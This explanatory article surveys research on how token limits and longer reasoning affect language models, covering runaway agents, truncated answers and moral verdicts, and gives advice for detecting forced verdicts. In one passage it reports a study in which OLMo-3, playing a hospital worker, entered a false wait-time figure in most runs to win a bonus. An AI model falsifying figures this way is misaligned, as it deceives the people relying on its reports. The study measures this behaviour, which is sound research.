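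Other models use up their whole output limit before they answer. *Same question, different history* (2026), an audit of how models answer questions about history, found that under a fixed limit glm-5.1 gave a complete answer in about 23% of cases and minimax-m2.7 in about 80%. The rates rose to about 95% and 99% after the auditors switched off reasoning for both models and raised the limit for minimax-m2.7. Without these changes, many users would have received an empty or broken answer, which is a poor default action for somebody who needs advice.

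A program can also force a model to begin its answer by inserting &lt;/think&gt;, the marker that closes the model's reasoning, but this doesn't guarantee a stop either. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) gives cases in which the answer turned into more reasoning and continued to the output limit. The limit therefore has to cover the answer as well as the reasoning.

Agents also need a limit on the number of model calls. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, carries out the actions it requests and gives it the results. If each call can produce at most 4,000 tokens and the program allows 50 calls, the model can write at most 200,000 tokens. Without the limit on calls, there is no maximum. The Nemotron report observes that agents in a runaway loop make more calls of ordinary length, so a limit on the length of each call would not catch them. Each tool the agent uses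 also needs a time limit, because the program may otherwise wait forever for one result.

*K-Bench* (2026) tested agents on real requests from scientists. Most of its 1,602 runs ended normally, but 224 filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account. About 47% of the runs that ended normally were successful in most of their assessments, compared with none of the others. An interrupted agent may also leave its work half done. If it stops after cancelling a patient's old appointment but before booking the new one, the patient is worse off than if it had never started, so designers need to specify how to undo or hand over unfinished actions.

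### What a model should do when a question stays open

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should treat moral questions as open and spread its confidence over several ethical views rather than adopt one theory. The constitution doesn't require Claude to settle a question before acting. Claude should keep a strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour, and if it has doubts about a task, it should prefer raising concerns or declining over more drastic steps.

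The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions. If Claude meets a persuasive argument for breaking one, it may admit that it can't answer the argument and still refuse, so it can act without first settling the debate. Refusing satisfies all the prohibitions at once, but according to the constitution, it can conflict with Claude's other values. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, models should describe the significant views fairly when a topic has several.

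Developers shape a model's behaviour in training with documents that suggest what to do when moral reasoning has no clear result. A trained model may not follow these documents, and they can't guarantee that the reasoning ends.

### Does more reasoning change the verdict?

Madur tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and current dilemmas such as autonomous weapons. He asked each model for a yes-or-no judgement three times with light reasoning and three times with reasoning off (or at its minimum, for Gemini). He then compared the majority verdicts from the two settings.

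| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that changed | Stated ethical theory changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

More reasoning changed few verdicts, and some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. When Madur repeated questions with the same settings, the verdict varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The models also used such different numbers of tokens that the table can't show how the effect grows with the length of the reasoning.

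The five models disagreed about 21 of the scenarios when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, the average number of pairs of models that agreed on these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes models agree more. Madur notes that the result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons he made. He also selected these scenarios because the models had disagreed about them, so agreement might have risen somewhat if he had asked again without reasoning. On four of the 79 scenarios where all five had agreed, one model disagreed with the others after reasoning.

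Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, studied a related judgement, whether somebody has broken a rule. For example, an apartment might ban shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the rule but does not defeat its purpose. For most of the reasoning models they tested, greater effort made no detectable difference to such judgements. The exceptions, GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5, gave the purpose more weight at higher effort.

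Reasoning may have a larger effect on what a model does than on what it judges to be right. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, asked models which option was right for a person in a scenario, and separately had them play that person. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital whose average emergency wait is 38 minutes. If she reports less than 30 minutes, the hospital will get a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that she should enter the true figure. When it played Dana and had to answer at once, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

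Reblitz-Richardson then let the models reason for up to 512 tokens about what was at stake before acting. In the control condition, the models restated the situation without evaluating it, under the same limit. On scenarios chosen because they had put the model under pressure, reasoning lowered the probability of the wrong option more than restating did, by about 8 percentage points for OLMo-3 and 35 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For OLMo-3, a single sentence naming the moral rule at stake produced about a third of the effect.

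### Does more reasoning improve it?

A study needs a standard of good moral judgement to show an improvement. The largest benchmark here, *MoReBench* (2025), scores the reasoning instead of the verdict. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote about 23,000 criteria for its 1,000 scenarios. A criterion might require the model to notice a particular person's interests or explain a trade-off. The benchmark doesn't favour a particular conclusion. When experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite answers to the same 30 dilemmas, the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55.

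The researchers tested 14 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. On average, the models' visible reasoning met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. (These are the averages in the results table; the article's text gives the lower figures of 77.5% and 41.5%.)

This scoring favors longer reasoning, which has more chances to meet a criterion. The largest model did not get the best score in any family, and the researchers suggest that smaller models may write out more of their steps. They therefore also calculated a corrected score by dividing the original by the average length in thousands of characters. A score of 60 for 3,000 characters becomes 20, while a score of 40 for 1,000 characters stays at 40. With this correction, the largest model came first in four of the five families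 that had several sizes. Neither score shows whether a given model reasons better with more time, because the main comparisons are between models.

Research on "overthinking" has found that extra reasoning can make answers worse, but the evidence is mostly from subjects other than ethics. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) covers mathematics and science, and warns that the effect may differ elsewhere. *MM-MoralBench* (2024), which tests models on moral questions with pictures, found that reasoning did not consistently help. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking did worse than the model it was built from. In one example, its reasoning alternated between the right and wrong verdicts and ended on the wrong one, while the original model answered correctly at once. In *CLASH* (2025), a study of high-stakes dilemmas, successful reasoning contained less checking and less working backwards from a goal than unsuccessful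 reasoning. This doesn't show that checking causes mistakes, since models may check more when a case is hard.

The most direct evidence of improvement is Reblitz-Richardson's finding that reasoning made models act more in line with their own judgements, but he also found a limit. In other scenarios, following a written approval procedure would let a serious loss fall on someone who wasn't there. Reasoning made OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to follow the procedure anyway, and made Llama-3.1 more likely to contact the person in charge of approval, who would not answer in time to prevent the loss. So reasoning mainly moved the models towards the stated rule, which helps people only when the rule protects them.

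Evidence on how longer reasoning affects language models' moral judgements is limited. Few experiments vary how long the same model reasons, many of the models tested are small or old, and there is often no agreed answer to judge the results against. Nobody has shown that doubling a model's token budget generally improves its moral judgements.

### A verdict reached or a verdict forced

A hospital might ask a model whether doctors should override a patient's refusal of treatment, and the model might answer "no". The hospital can't tell from that answer alone whether the model finished its reasoning or the program cut the reasoning off at a set limit and made it answer.

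Model providers usually return a code that indicates whether a text ended with the end token or at a limit. The code identifies answers that were cut off, but it can miss cases where the reasoning was cut off. If a program interrupts the reasoning and makes the model answer, the model can write "no" followed by an end token, and the code will indicate a normal ending. The hospital therefore needs a separate record of whether the reasoning was complete.

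In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within 512 tokens in only 8% of runs, so most of its choices were forced before it had finished. When he let it continue to 2,048 tokens in 16 scenarios, its choice changed in four, three of which involved harm to a third party. The changes went in both directions. Sixteen scenarios are too few to estimate reliably how often longer reasoning changes the choice.

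A model can also reach its answer long before the limit and keep going. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studied models with 60% of their connections removed to save memory. About 40% of their unfinished attempts already contained the correct answer, typically after some 2,000 tokens, or an eighth of the text. The researchers found these answers by searching for phrases such as "thus the answer". This method works less well for moral questions, because a sentence such as "so the doctors should respect her refusal" may be the model's conclusion or a position it is about to reject.

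Sometimes a model leaves no visible reasoning to search. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), two models failed to finish 942 of 1,600 attempts at medical questions, and only 14 of the unfinished attempts left any visible text. Providers of closed models often show a summary instead of the full reasoning, and the summary may not reveal that an argument broke off. Even complete reasoning may not explain a model's choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that some gave sophisticated moral justifications for choices that fit a much simpler kind of reasoning.

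The hospital can learn more by asking the question with different token limits, such as 500, 2,000 and 8,000. If the answer is "no" every time, the limit probably didn't determine it, although a longer run might change it. If the answer changes with the limit, the hospital should give the case to an ethics committee rather than rely on the answer the model had when it ran out of tokens.
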